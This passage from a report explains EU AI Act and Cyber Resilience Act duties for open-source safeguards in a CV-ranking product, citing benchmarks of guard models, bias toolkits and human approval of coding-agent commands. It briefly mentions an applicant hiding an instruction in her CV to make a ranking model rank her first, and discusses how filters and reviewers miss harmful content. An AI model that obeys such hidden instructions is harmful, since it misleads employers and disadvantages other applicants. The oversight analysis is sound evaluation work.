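Schnurr also proposes limits on what a provider may ask a supplier. The supplier would have to answer only if the provider needed the information for a specific duty under the Act and the request did not go beyond the state of the art. The more a component influenced the risks of the whole system, the more the provider could ask about it. The vendor could ask a lot about a ranking model it had bought, for example, but little about a font library. A supplier could also rule out high-risk uses in its terms, unless it had advertised its product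 for them or otherwise knew of such a use and accepted it. Article 25(4) currently contains no such opt-out.

These proposals would suit large suppliers with thousands of customers. CERRE discloses that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series, but says the views are the author's alone. His practical objection to direct agreements still seems right, because a vendor can't sign one with a company it can't identify.

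#### What the vendor loses when nobody has to sign

The vendor may lose less information than expected, since the module's code, its bug reports and usually its tests are public. But the volunteers have no duty to tell the vendor about problems. If another company discovers that the module releases actions that a reviewer rejected, the vendor will learn of it only by following the project's bug reports. The vendor also can't require the volunteers to explain the module's behavior when an authority asks about it, or to repair the module by a certain date.

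If the vendor paid a firm to support the module, Article 25(4) would presumably require an agreement with that firm, though still not with the volunteers. The firm would be supplying a service for money and not under an open-source licence.

*Recital 89*, on the AI Act Service Desk's website, only encourages open-source developers to document their work, and gives model cards and data sheets as examples. A model card typically summarises what a model is for, how well it did in tests and where it fails, and a data sheet describes a dataset. Both would help a vendor that uses an open guard model, but they are of little use for an approval module, which contains no model or training data. A frank list of known faults would be more useful there.

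### General-purpose AI models

Developers of large open models are in a different position, because the Act treats them as providers and gives them duties of their own. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties of everyone who provides a general-purpose AI model. They must:

- prepare technical documentation for the authorities;
- give documentation to companies that build on the model;
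- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if they are based elsewhere.

Article 53(2) exempts open-source developers from both documentation duties, and Article 54(6) exempts them from appointing a representative. The European Commission explains that the duties on copyright and training content remain because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what its developer trained it on. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. A developer that uploads its model to another company's repository is still the provider.

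The exemptions apply only if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its architecture and information on how to use it. The Commission expects this information to cover the model's capabilities and limitations and the technical means of building it into a system. An integrator should therefore get some basic documentation even from an exempt developer, but it may not learn how the developer selected and cleaned the training data, which the ordinary documentation for integrators would cover.

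None of the open-source exemptions apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. Providers of these models must evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) is relevant to how much missing documentation matters for hiring software. The researchers worked with software developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn the Act's high-risk requirements into questions for the provider of a recruitment system. The system uses somebody else's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. One question is which features of an applicant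 the provider assumes will predict good performance in the job.

The study found gaps even where no exemption applies. The documentation a model provider must give its customers covers only part of what it must prepare for the authorities. For example, only the authorities receive a detailed account of the training process and the reasons for the main design choices. An agreement under Article 25(4) could fill this gap, and the Act invites the Commission's AI Office to publish voluntary model contract terms for such agreements. Punzi and colleagues report that the Office has not yet done so.

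Their analysis is mainly about closed models, and they did not measure how often providers lack information in practice. Still, their examples suggest that access to a model partly makes up for missing documentation. A provider using any model can delete one item from a CV and see how the score changes. If the model is open, the provider can also analyse which features contributed to a score and run the same tests on each new version. However, it can't learn from testing why the developer chose certain training data.

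### Is an open guard model exempt?

Suppose the vendor adds a feature that writes a short explanation of each ranking, and uses an open guard model to block explanations with discriminatory language. Article 25(4) is unclear on whether the guard's developer must make a written agreement with the vendor.

The exemption is best read as covering open models other than general-purpose ones, though a recent change made this less clear. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things whose suppliers must make an agreement, next to "tools, services, components, or processes". The exemption, in the European Commission's consolidated text, mentions AI models only to exclude general-purpose ones, so a strict reader could conclude that no open model is exempt. But if models were not a kind of component, the text would not have needed to exclude general-purpose models from the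 exempt components. Recital 103 also counts models among "AI components", and Schnurr, writing just before the change, took "components" to include models.

Under the European Commission's indicative test, a guard model counts as a general-purpose model if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A small classifier that only returns a score would normally not qualify. However, many guards start as general language models, which the guards' developers then fine-tune, or train further, on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text.

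An illustration shows the difference in scale. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. For a guard that someone has fine-tuned from a model with 8 billion parameters, the figures might be:

| Step | Training text | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the original model | 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 7.2 × 10^23 |
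| Fine-tuning it into a guard | 100 million tokens | 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^8 | 4.8 × 10^18 |

The original model took 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train, which is over the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The indicative criterion is that the modification took more than a third of the operations used to train the original. Here, a third is 2.4 × 10^23 operations, 50,000 times as many as the fine-tuning in the example took. The guard's developer would have to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens to reach that number.

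Fine-tuning the model therefore probably does not, on its own, give the guard's developer the duties of a general-purpose model provider, such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a training summary.

The exemption in Article 25(4) depends on what a third party supplies, not on whether that party is a "provider" under the one-third rule. It therefore matters whether the guard is still a general-purpose model, which the one-third rule doesn't settle. The guidelines count the operations behind borrowed weights toward a model's cumulative total, although they use that total mainly to identify models with systemic risk. If the same approach applies here, the guard's total includes the original model's 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Because the guard also generates text, it would then meet the indicative test for a general-purpose model.

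But the European Commission makes an exception for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks well. For example, a model for transcribing speech would not be general-purpose even after 10^24 operations of training. A guard that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" seems similar. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is harder to classify because it reads a written policy and explains its reasoning. A sensible test is to ask the guard to translate a letter, summarise a report and write a short program. If it does these well, fine-tuning has not made it narrow, and the exception probably doesn't cover it.

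Strangely, a developer with no documentation duties under Article 53 would then have to make a written agreement with every provider that built its guard into a high-risk system, including providers it had never heard of. Schnurr's proposal would avoid this by limiting Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contractual relationship with the provider about the high-risk system. A download under a standard licence hardly counts as one. But his proposal would also mean that the lawmakers' decision to leave general-purpose models out of the exemption had little effect on models that people download.

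Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't identify who must document what the fine-tuning changed when the modification stays below one third. The law firm thinks the duty implicitly remains with the original provider, unless the modified model reaches the market under the modifier's own name. For commercial models, it recommends contracts that require the modifier to report its changes and allow audits. Adding such conditions to an open-source licence could make the original provider lose its exemption. If the original model is open-source and exempt, there may be nobody with a duty to document the training that turned it into a guard.

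The thresholds could change, as the Commission has promised to review them as it gains experience. In late July 2026 Mayer Brown still gave 10^23 operations as the current figure, though it wrongly dated the guidelines to 2026. No revised guidelines seem to have been published by early December.

### When someone turns an open-source system into a high-risk one

If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to help it comply. The paragraph has no open-source exemption, so Article 2(12) determines whether it can bind an open-source developer, and the result is rather arbitrary.

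An open-source program that sorts office documents and never interacts with the public is outside the Act under Article 2(12), so its developer should owe no help to an employer who adapts it to rank CVs. An open-source chat assistant, by contrast, falls under Article 50, so the Act applies to it, apparently including Article 25(2). If a company released the assistant as part of its business and an employer then set it up to rank applicants, the company could have to supply documentation and disclose known failures. Recital 89 covers tools and components, not complete systems, so it would not protect the company.

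The developer can avoid the duty by clearly ruling out such a change in advance. Putting this in the licence could raise doubts about whether the licence is still open-source. A prominent notice in the documentation might be enough, since Article 25(2) doesn't require the statement to be a licence term. It would help if the Commission's planned guidelines on Article 25 confirmed this. Until then, a cautious developer would include the notice, and an employer that wants to adapt the assistant should expect no help from the developer.

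### Where openness is no excuse: the new bans

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Article 2(12) does not exempt open-source systems from this prohibition. According to Osborne, the maximum fine for a prohibited practice is at least €35 million.

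The ban on supplying such systems applies if generating this material is the system's purpose. It also applies if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that requires no "significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the ban covers general-purpose image, video and audio generators as well as "nudifier" apps. A company that uses a generator breaks the ban only if it does so to produce the prohibited material.

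Recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus, in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must account for attempts to get round them.

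The recital mentions open source only in connection with correcting misuse. When people get past the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, considering its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". This allows for how much a provider can still change after release. A company that runs an image generator on its own website can block a user or repair a filter for everyone at once. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can publish a corrected version and a warning but can't change their copies.

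Open-source developers must still prevent misuse in the first place, which may be harder for them. A filter that users can switch off by changing one setting probably isn't an adequate safeguard, since changing a setting is hardly a significant technical modification. Retraining a model until it stops refusing might be one, but the recital doesn't specify what counts. The effects of cleaned training data and trained refusals remain in a downloaded model, whereas abuse detection needs somebody to operate it. The bans apply to AI systems, and weights alone are not a system, so a developer who publishes only weights might argue that the ban applies to whoever adds the interface.

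A company that builds an image app on an open generator can use an open guard model as one of its safeguards. It must then be able to show that the guard works in its app, which requires testing. Recital 13 allows tests for child abuse material only where national law provides a defence. If the guard is inadequate, the company has broken the ban, but the guard's maintainer has not, because a guard model generates no images.

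## Do open-source safeguards do what they claim, and how can a provider check?

Some open-source safeguards do what they claim on the kind of material they were designed for. The best open guard models catch about 95% of clearly harmful prompts in independent tests, but others miss a third or even half of the harmful items on broader tests. One guard model catches 92% of harmful prompts in English but only 43% in Arabic. Bias-testing toolkits can give different figures for the same model, and most automated compliance checkers don't cover the AI Act's detailed high-risk requirements. Human reviewers are meant to catch what the software misses, but they often fail. The vendor in the CV-ranking example therefore has to test each safeguard in its own product.

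### Three kinds of failure

Different people are in a position to notice different failures.

| Failure | Example in the CV-ranking program | Who can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard does not work as described | The approval module releases a rejection that a recruiter stopped | The maintainer, other users of the code, and the vendor if it tests the module |
| It works but does not fit the use | A filter that does well in English misses discriminatory remarks in German | The vendor, which knows the intended use, and later the employer, which sees real cases |
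| Somebody has switched it off or misconfigured it | The employer's IT staff disable the hold on rejections in a busy week | The employer, or the vendor if it hosts the program |

The maintainer can't notice a wrong setting, because it doesn't know where its code is running. The employer may also overlook one, since a program with no hold on rejections runs faster and a disabled filter raises no false alarms. An easy check is to send a known bad case through the live system every day and see whether anything stops it.

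People often switch safeguards off in at least one product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with the company's coding agent start in a mode that skips approval requests.

### Guard models

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 filters from 17 developers, including open guard models and general-purpose models instructed to act as filters. None of the three researchers sells guard models. To test how the filters handle incoming messages, they used 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and 300 harmless ones. Alibaba's open model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B did best, catching 94.9% of the harmful prompts without flagging any harmless ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 caught 93.1% and flagged less than 1% of the harmless ones.

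The test was fairly easy, though, because the researchers left out borderline content. *Exstill* (2026) reports a harder test, which uses harmless prompts that sound harmful. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of these. The paper promotes a competing guard, which flagged 9.8%, so its choice of test may not be neutral. Still, Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms in BELLS-O, which suggests that the false-alarm rate depends heavily on which harmless material the testers choose. The CV of a bomb disposal expert or an addiction counsellor, for example, contains many phrases that sound harmful.

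*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four older guard models on the same set of about 1,200 English items from six public benchmarks, half of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, while one of the benchmarks has 14, so its high miss rate is mostly due to a mismatch between the model and the test, which a buyer could have foreseen by reading the policy. All four guards flagged fewer harmless items than the average general-purpose model in the same role, which flagged 32.9% of them.

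Guard models also differ in what they classify as unsafe. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) tested three of them on 257,210 sentences that had passed filters for cleaning training data. The number flagged as unsafe ranged from 3,921 to 10,800, depending on the model. About a third of Llama Guard's flags concerned privacy, while more than a fifth of Qwen3Guard's concerned politically sensitive topics. Each model may be applying its own policy correctly. But a guard that is strict about personal data seems a poor choice for CVs, which consist mostly of such data, and one that flags political content might flag an applicant who once worked for a party.

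The language of a prompt also makes a large difference to whether a guard model catches it. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each of three guard models caught on one multilingual test. The figures come from *CultureGuard* (2025), which promotes a rival guard.

| Guard model | English | Arabic | Thai | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 91.8 | 43.5 | 46.4 | 54.9 |
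| Llama Guard 3 | 68.7 | 62.5 | 66.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 64.1 | 50.5 | 59.4 | 61.0 |

NVIDIA's Nemotron model is the best of the three in English and the worst in every other language tested. On another test in the same paper, its F1 score, which combines missed harms and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 82.7 in English to 56.6 in German.

A filter can also work well on one kind of content and badly on another. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examined a system that writes marketing texts. Its filter blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful texts, but it let through 34% of the 150 deceptive but technically true claims tested. If its makers designed it to block abuse, it worked as described but didn't suit this use.

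None of these studies covers rule-based filters, approval modules or audit loggers. How well these tools work depends so much on each developer's settings that a general score would be of limited use, and the vendor has to test its own configuration.

### Bias-testing toolkits

Nobody seems to have published a head-to-head test of the two best-known toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. *RISED* (2026) comes closest, comparing Fairlearn with its own new tool on the same healthcare model. Both tools showed that the model predicted better for some groups than for others, but Fairlearn measured the gap as 0.031 and the new tool as 0.059. Neither figure is wrong; they differ because Fairlearn's compares only racial groups, while the other also takes account of sex, age and insurance.

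*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) also points out that fairness has several definitions, which can conflict. In the earlier example, a hiring model shortlisted 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.67. If 60 of the men and 40 of the women were qualified, and the model shortlisted only qualified people, then it shortlisted half of the qualified people in each group, a ratio of 1. Two people could therefore use the same toolkit on the same results and report opposite conclusions. Which measure is better depends partly on whether the employer's idea of "qualified" is fair, which a toolkit can't determine.

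According to *seeBias* (2025), neither toolkit directly implements calibration checks, which would test, for example, whether a predicted 70% chance of doing well in the job is equally accurate for women and men.

The toolkits also offer methods for reducing bias, but these don't always work. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tried AI Fairness 360 on models for hiring and lending. They could not get satisfactory fairness figures for gender and nationality at the same time, so they removed both from the models' data, and the hiring model's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 84.5%. This was one project with data on only 528 people, so other users may get better results.

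### Automated compliance checkers

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 checkers and analysed 48 reports that eight questionnaire-type checkers produced on six invented cases, including CV screening. Ten of the 12 covered whether a system is high-risk, but only four or five covered each of the requirements that follow from a high-risk classification, such as logging and human oversight. None checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. One chatbot-style checker classified the same system as prohibited with one language model and as high-risk with a newer one.

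Tao and colleagues warn of a "false sense of compliance". They did not determine the legally correct answer for every case, so their study is better evidence of what the checkers cover than of how often they are right. They selected the tools in September 2025, and some may have improved since.

The evidence on whether language models agree with legal experts is better. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 120 extracts from the technical documentation of invented high-risk systems. Three people with legal training had rated each extract's compliance from 1 to 5. The models' agreement with the experts' median rating ranged from 0.62 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

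The experts agreed only moderately (0.65 on a similar scale), so the right answer isn't always clear. The weakest model, o3 mini, was also far too lenient, rating 54.2% of the extracts above the experts' median and 1.7% below it. Newer models may well do better, but they would still be judging a product's documentation, which can be excellent even when the product is faulty.

Buying a specialised assistant may not help. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 questions about the AI Act to five purpose-built assistants and three off-the-shelf ones, and concluded that specialist development alone does not guarantee better performance.

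Checks that run on the actual system look more promising. Paul and Nandy turned parts of the Act into 43 pass-or-fail tests and tried them on two systems. The tests reproduced all 12 findings of a manual audit. For the larger job, they cut the work from 72 hours to 18, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures. However, Paul and Nandy evaluated their own tool, and only on two systems. None of these four studies tested source-code scanners such as AIR Blackbox.

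### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

In the summer of 2023 Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for jobs or loans. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants. Some decided alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, but its members followed the advice just as often as those with the fair AI.

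Without AI, the participants favoured women over men, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. They didn't follow it blindly, since they chose the applicant with a clearly better grade only about 55% of the time, and they partly overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends such guidelines, training and continuous monitoring of outcomes.

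*BiasLab* (2026) cites another experiment in which, up to 90% of the time, people chose the candidates that a racially biased AI favoured. Without the AI, they had selected candidates from each group at equal rates.

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters could look at an AI's recommendations before searching the CV database themselves. Those who did both produced lists that were fairer between men and women than lists made by the AI or by recruiters alone. The portal hid names, photos and gender, which may have helped, and the recruiters looked for further candidates instead of only approving those the AI recommended. The recruiters also chose when to use the recommendations, so the vacancies in each group may have differed in other ways.

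Holding every rejection until someone clicks is more like the approval requests in coding agents, which worked poorly in a test by Anthropic. It had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approvals with an automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so people may be more careful in real life.

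In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Many of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. But they may well consider one substantial question more carefully than dozens of small ones.

A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to how well they reviewed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing hidden defects. In an experiment from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new screen design helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

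*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most such experiments use artificial checking tasks. Their results can't predict how many wrong rejections a particular employer's recruiters will stop. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs its own tests, and employers would do well to treat it that way too.

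### The vendor's checks, in order

The open guard model from the earlier CV-ranking example screens the program's explanations for discriminatory language and holds back anything it flags until a person has looked at it. Its maintainer advertises a detection rate of 95%. All the figures in this example are invented.

#### 1. Map each legal requirement to a feature

The vendor lists each requirement the AI Act sets for a high-risk system, along with the feature meant to meet it, who has to operate that feature and what test result would count as a pass. A compliance checker can help with a first draft of the list. The list will show gaps, such as an approval module that lets a recruiter stop a rejection but doesn't help her understand the ranking.

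The vendor should set the pass mark before testing, or it will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. Here it requires the filter to catch at least 85% of discriminatory explanations.

#### 2. Test on data from the intended use

Published results can help the vendor choose a filter but can't replace its own test. Even BELLS-O, which tests AI-generated text separately, leaves hate speech out of that test. The vendor needs to test the filter on explanations from its own program, in each language it sells in, labeled by people who understand discrimination.

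If a provider needs artificial examples to test a filter, it shouldn't generate them with a model closely related to the filter. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model scored 97% on a test that contained prompts from another Mistral model. When Waibl and colleagues had a different model paraphrase those prompts, the score fell to 94%.

The vendor collects 200 discriminatory explanations, and the filter catches 178 of them, or 89%. Because chance affects any sample, the vendor also calculates a 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions), which runs from about 84% to 93%. The advertised catch rate of 95% is above this range, so the filter probably does worse on these explanations than on the maintainer's test material. The maintainer's figure may still be accurate for that material.

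The interval also reaches just below the pass mark of 85%, so the vendor can't yet be confident that the filter passes. With about 940 cases and the same 89%, the interval would run from 87% to 91%, which would be enough.

The vendor must also test the filter on harmless explanations. The filter flags 30 out of 1,000, a false-alarm rate of 3%, with a confidence interval of about 2% to 4%.

#### 3. Fix the version

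The vendor should ship exactly the code, weights, settings and prompt it tested, and turn off automatic updates. A developer who tidies up a prompt might not think of that as a new version, but even a small change can affect which errors the model makes. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompts for four general-purpose models. In 4 of 12 comparisons, the main type of error reversed, so a model that had mostly missed harmful content now mostly flagged harmless content, or vice versa.

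#### 4. Set thresholds

The vendor has to choose the score at which the filter withholds an explanation. It shouldn't read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of discrimination. In Hu's study, the guard models' confidence differed from their actual accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data. It is safer to choose the cut-off from test results and then confirm it on cases not used to choose it.

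The right cut-off also depends on how rare the problem is. If employers generate 100,000 explanations a year and 1% are discriminatory, the tested setting gives these results:

| | Discriminatory | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back by the filter | 890 | 2,970 | 3,860 |
| Let through | 110 | 96,030 | 96,140 |
| All explanations | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The filter misses about 110 discriminatory explanations, compared with 50 at the advertised rate. Reviewers see about 3,860 alerts, of which only 23% are real. This share is low despite a 3% false-alarm rate because there are 99 harmless explanations for every discriminatory one.

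Suppose a lower cut-off would catch 95% but raise false alarms to 8%. The filter would miss only 50 discriminatory explanations, but reviewers would see 8,870 alerts, of which 11% would be real. Hu gives a formula for comparing such options:

cost = (1 − p) × F + p × w × M

Here p is the share of harmful items, F the false-alarm rate, M the share of harmful items that the filter misses, and w how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the example, the lower cut-off prevents 60 misses but adds 4,950 false alarms, or about 83 for each miss prevented, so the two settings are equally good when w is about 83. The vendor should lower the cut-off if it considers one discriminatory explanation worse than 83 unnecessary checks. To use the formula, the vendor has to make that judgement and state it as a value for w.

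#### 5. Train reviewers, and test them

The employer has to assign capable reviewers, but the vendor can supply training material based on its tests. This should include examples of what the filter misses and what it wrongly flags, and guidance on when to overrule it. Because about three alerts in four are false, reviewers could easily get into the habit of dismissing them.

The employer can measure this by mixing known bad cases into the queue, provided the test doesn't affect real applicants. If reviewers recognise 80% of the discriminatory explanations the filter holds back, they stop 712 of the 890. The other 178 get out, along with the 110 the filter missed, so the filter and reviewers together stop 71% of the 1,000, well below the filter's 89%.

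The same method works for the hold on rejections, where the workload is much heavier. Anthropic's results suggest keeping review sessions short, and it would make sense to place some of the known bad cases near the end.

#### 6. Retest after updates

Pinning a version only postpones updates, since the vendor will eventually need security fixes. Changes elsewhere in the system can matter too. Paul and Nandy describe an advisory chatbot whose operator rebuilt its document collection three times in six weeks. The share of answers with invented content rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, although the model had not changed. A new language, kind of job or prompt should therefore also lead to a retest.

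Paul and Nandy propose a rule for how far results on robustness tests may fall, which would also suit a filter's detection rate. The required rate is either a fixed minimum or the rate in the provider's documentation minus a tolerance, whichever is higher. With a minimum of 85%, a documented rate of 89% and a tolerance of 3 points, a new version of the filter must reach 86%. If it catches 170 of the same 200 cases, or 85%, it fails, even though it meets the minimum.

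If the vendor tests both versions on the same cases, it can see which results changed. The new version might miss 12 explanations that the old one caught and catch 4 that the old one missed. If most of the 12 are about pregnancy, the vendor knows what to ask the maintainer, although the maintainer doesn't have to answer.

#### 7. Keep the records

The vendor should keep the test cases and their labels, the results, the exact versions and settings, the thresholds and the reasons for them, the training material, and every retest, including the failures. An inventory of components shows which version is in the product but not how well it performed. The employer should record changes to the settings so it can later find out who disabled a hold and how many rejections went out while it was disabled.

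The reasons for a threshold are easy to leave out because they seem obvious when someone chooses it. Paul and Nandy's tool stores each threshold with its source so that an auditor can dispute it. If an authority asks the vendor why it accepted a filter that misses 11% of discriminatory remarks, the vendor can then show which other threshold it considered and what drawbacks that one would have had.

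## What security checks does EU law require on open-source components?

From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires a company that sells software in the EU under its own name to take care that open-source components don't make the product insecure. The company has this duty even if volunteers wrote the component and gave it away. In the CV-ranking example, that company is the vendor.

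The Act is about cybersecurity, so the vendor has to consider, for example, whether somebody could use the logger to steal applicants' data or get malicious code into the approval module. Passing these checks does not show that a filter detects discrimination or that an approval step stops a rejection.

### One manufacturer for the whole product

The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that can connect to a device or network. Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024) reproduces the main duties. Before selling a product, the manufacturer must assess its cybersecurity risks, design it accordingly, document the result and affix the CE marking. It must also list the product's components in a software bill of materials. After the sale, it must deal with security flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for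 less time. Because the vendor releases its program in January 2028, it will normally have to fix flaws until at least January 2033.

These duties cover every component of the product. Article 13(5) requires "due diligence" on third-party components, expressly including open-source components not supplied commercially. If a security flaw appears in the approval module in 2031 and the two volunteers no longer maintain it, the vendor itself must repair or replace the module.

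The European Commission approved guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a manufacturer is responsible for its product's compliance, but doesn't become responsible for a free component's compliance by using it. The vendor can therefore switch off an insecure feature of the logger that it doesn't need, without fixing it for other users. The guidance isn't binding, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* notes that it can't be formally adopted until all the translations are ready.

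### What the vendor has to check

Recital 34 of the Act suggests four checks, of which a manufacturer should consider one or more:

- see whether the component's manufacturer has shown that it complies with the Act, for instance by looking for a CE marking;
- look at the history of its security updates;
- search public databases for known vulnerabilities in it;
- carry out additional security tests.

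The first check is of little use for most free components, because they have no manufacturer in the Act's sense and so no CE marking. How far the vendor must take the other checks depends on the component's nature and risk, but the Act contains no scale for this.

The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) describes a method in which the manufacturer first works out what its product needs from the component to be secure, then verifies that the component provides it. The manufacturer can use the component's documentation as evidence and, where appropriate, run its own tests. For the CV-ranking program, this might lead to the following checks.

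| Component | Main security risk | Reasonable checks |
|---|---|---|
| A package that formats dates | Small, if it handles no sensitive data | Update history and a database search |
| Logger | Somebody reads or alters records about applicants | The same, plus tests of who can open and change the log |
| Approval module | Somebody without authority approves or releases a rejection | The same, plus attempts to get past the hold, and a plan in case the volunteers stop |
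| Guard model | A tampered file, or text that manipulates the model | Confirmation that the file is the one its developer published, plus tests with hostile text |

The Act bars manufacturers from releasing products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject to the risk assessment. The draft treats a flaw as known once a prominent public database lists it, so a vendor can't avoid the rule by not looking for flaws. The vendor may still conclude that nobody could exploit the flaw under practical conditions in its own program. But it can't accept a serious risk merely because the repair is expensive. Orrick explains that the vendor must apply the law's standard rather than its own tolerance for risk.

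### Security flaws and safeguards that simply don't work

In the earlier example, the vendor's filter missed 11% of discriminatory explanations. This isn't a vulnerability, because the filter makes these mistakes without any attacker. The approval module also released a stopped rejection without an attacker, so that isn't a vulnerability either. It is still a problem under the AI Act, however well the module does in a security check.

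Some faults belong to both categories. If a recruiter could alter a web request to release rejections in a colleague's name, the module would have a security hole and the program's oversight would be defective. An applicant might also hide an instruction in her CV that makes the ranking model put her first, but it is less clear when a language model's susceptibility to such tricks counts as a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission has said it may publish guidance on how that Act fits together with the AI Act.

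Under Article 13(4), a vendor can include the cybersecurity assessment in a risk assessment that another EU law requires, but the vendor would still need separate tests for the two kinds of fault.

### Who has which role

Under the final guidance, responsibility for open-source software lies with its maintainer, not with people who only contribute code. The maintainer's obligations depend on whether they are a private individual or an organisation and whether they make money from the software.

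| Party | In the CV-ranking example | Duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Individual maintainer who doesn't monetise the software | The two volunteers behind the approval module | None |
| Contributor without control over the project | Somebody who sends the volunteers a bug fix | None |
| Open-source steward | The foundation behind the bias-testing library | A short list of steward duties |
| Company with free and paid versions | The logger's maintainer | A manufacturer's duties for the paid edition, and a steward's for the free one |
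| Integrator that sells a product | The vendor | A manufacturer's duties for the whole program |

The Open Source Security Foundation's *CRA Readiness Guide for Maintainers and Developers* confirms that volunteers take on no duties merely by publishing or maintaining code. But if the two volunteers set up a company to run the project, the company could become a steward, because a steward must be a legal person.

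The logger's free and paid editions may have almost the same code, but only the paid one must have a CE marking and a manufacturer that fixes its security flaws throughout a support period. The vendor took the free edition, so it has to do more of this work itself.

The employer is only a user. If its data team built the program for internal use, the employer would apparently still fall outside the Act, which applies to products that a company supplies on the market, but it would be a provider under the AI Act.

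#### When free software becomes commercial

A software publisher counts as a manufacturer if it charges for the software, uses free software to sell something else, or requires users' personal data for reasons other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. The March draft's example of the second case is a free VPN app, which encrypts internet traffic and lets users pay for extra servers.

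Selling optional support or training does not make the software commercial. If the volunteers sold the vendor a day of consulting, they would still have no duties as manufacturers. The vendor could also pay them to add a feature, provided they published the result for everyone. According to the draft, an individual may bundle paid support with the software if the price covers only costs, including reasonable living expenses.

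Donations usually don't count as a price, even if they exceed the cost of the project. They do if they are a condition of access in practice, for example if only donors receive security updates. If a non-profit organisation spends all its earnings after costs on non-profit aims, its open-source software doesn't count as being on the "market", even when it brings in money. The draft's example is a free browser that earns money from search engines.

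#### What stewards owe

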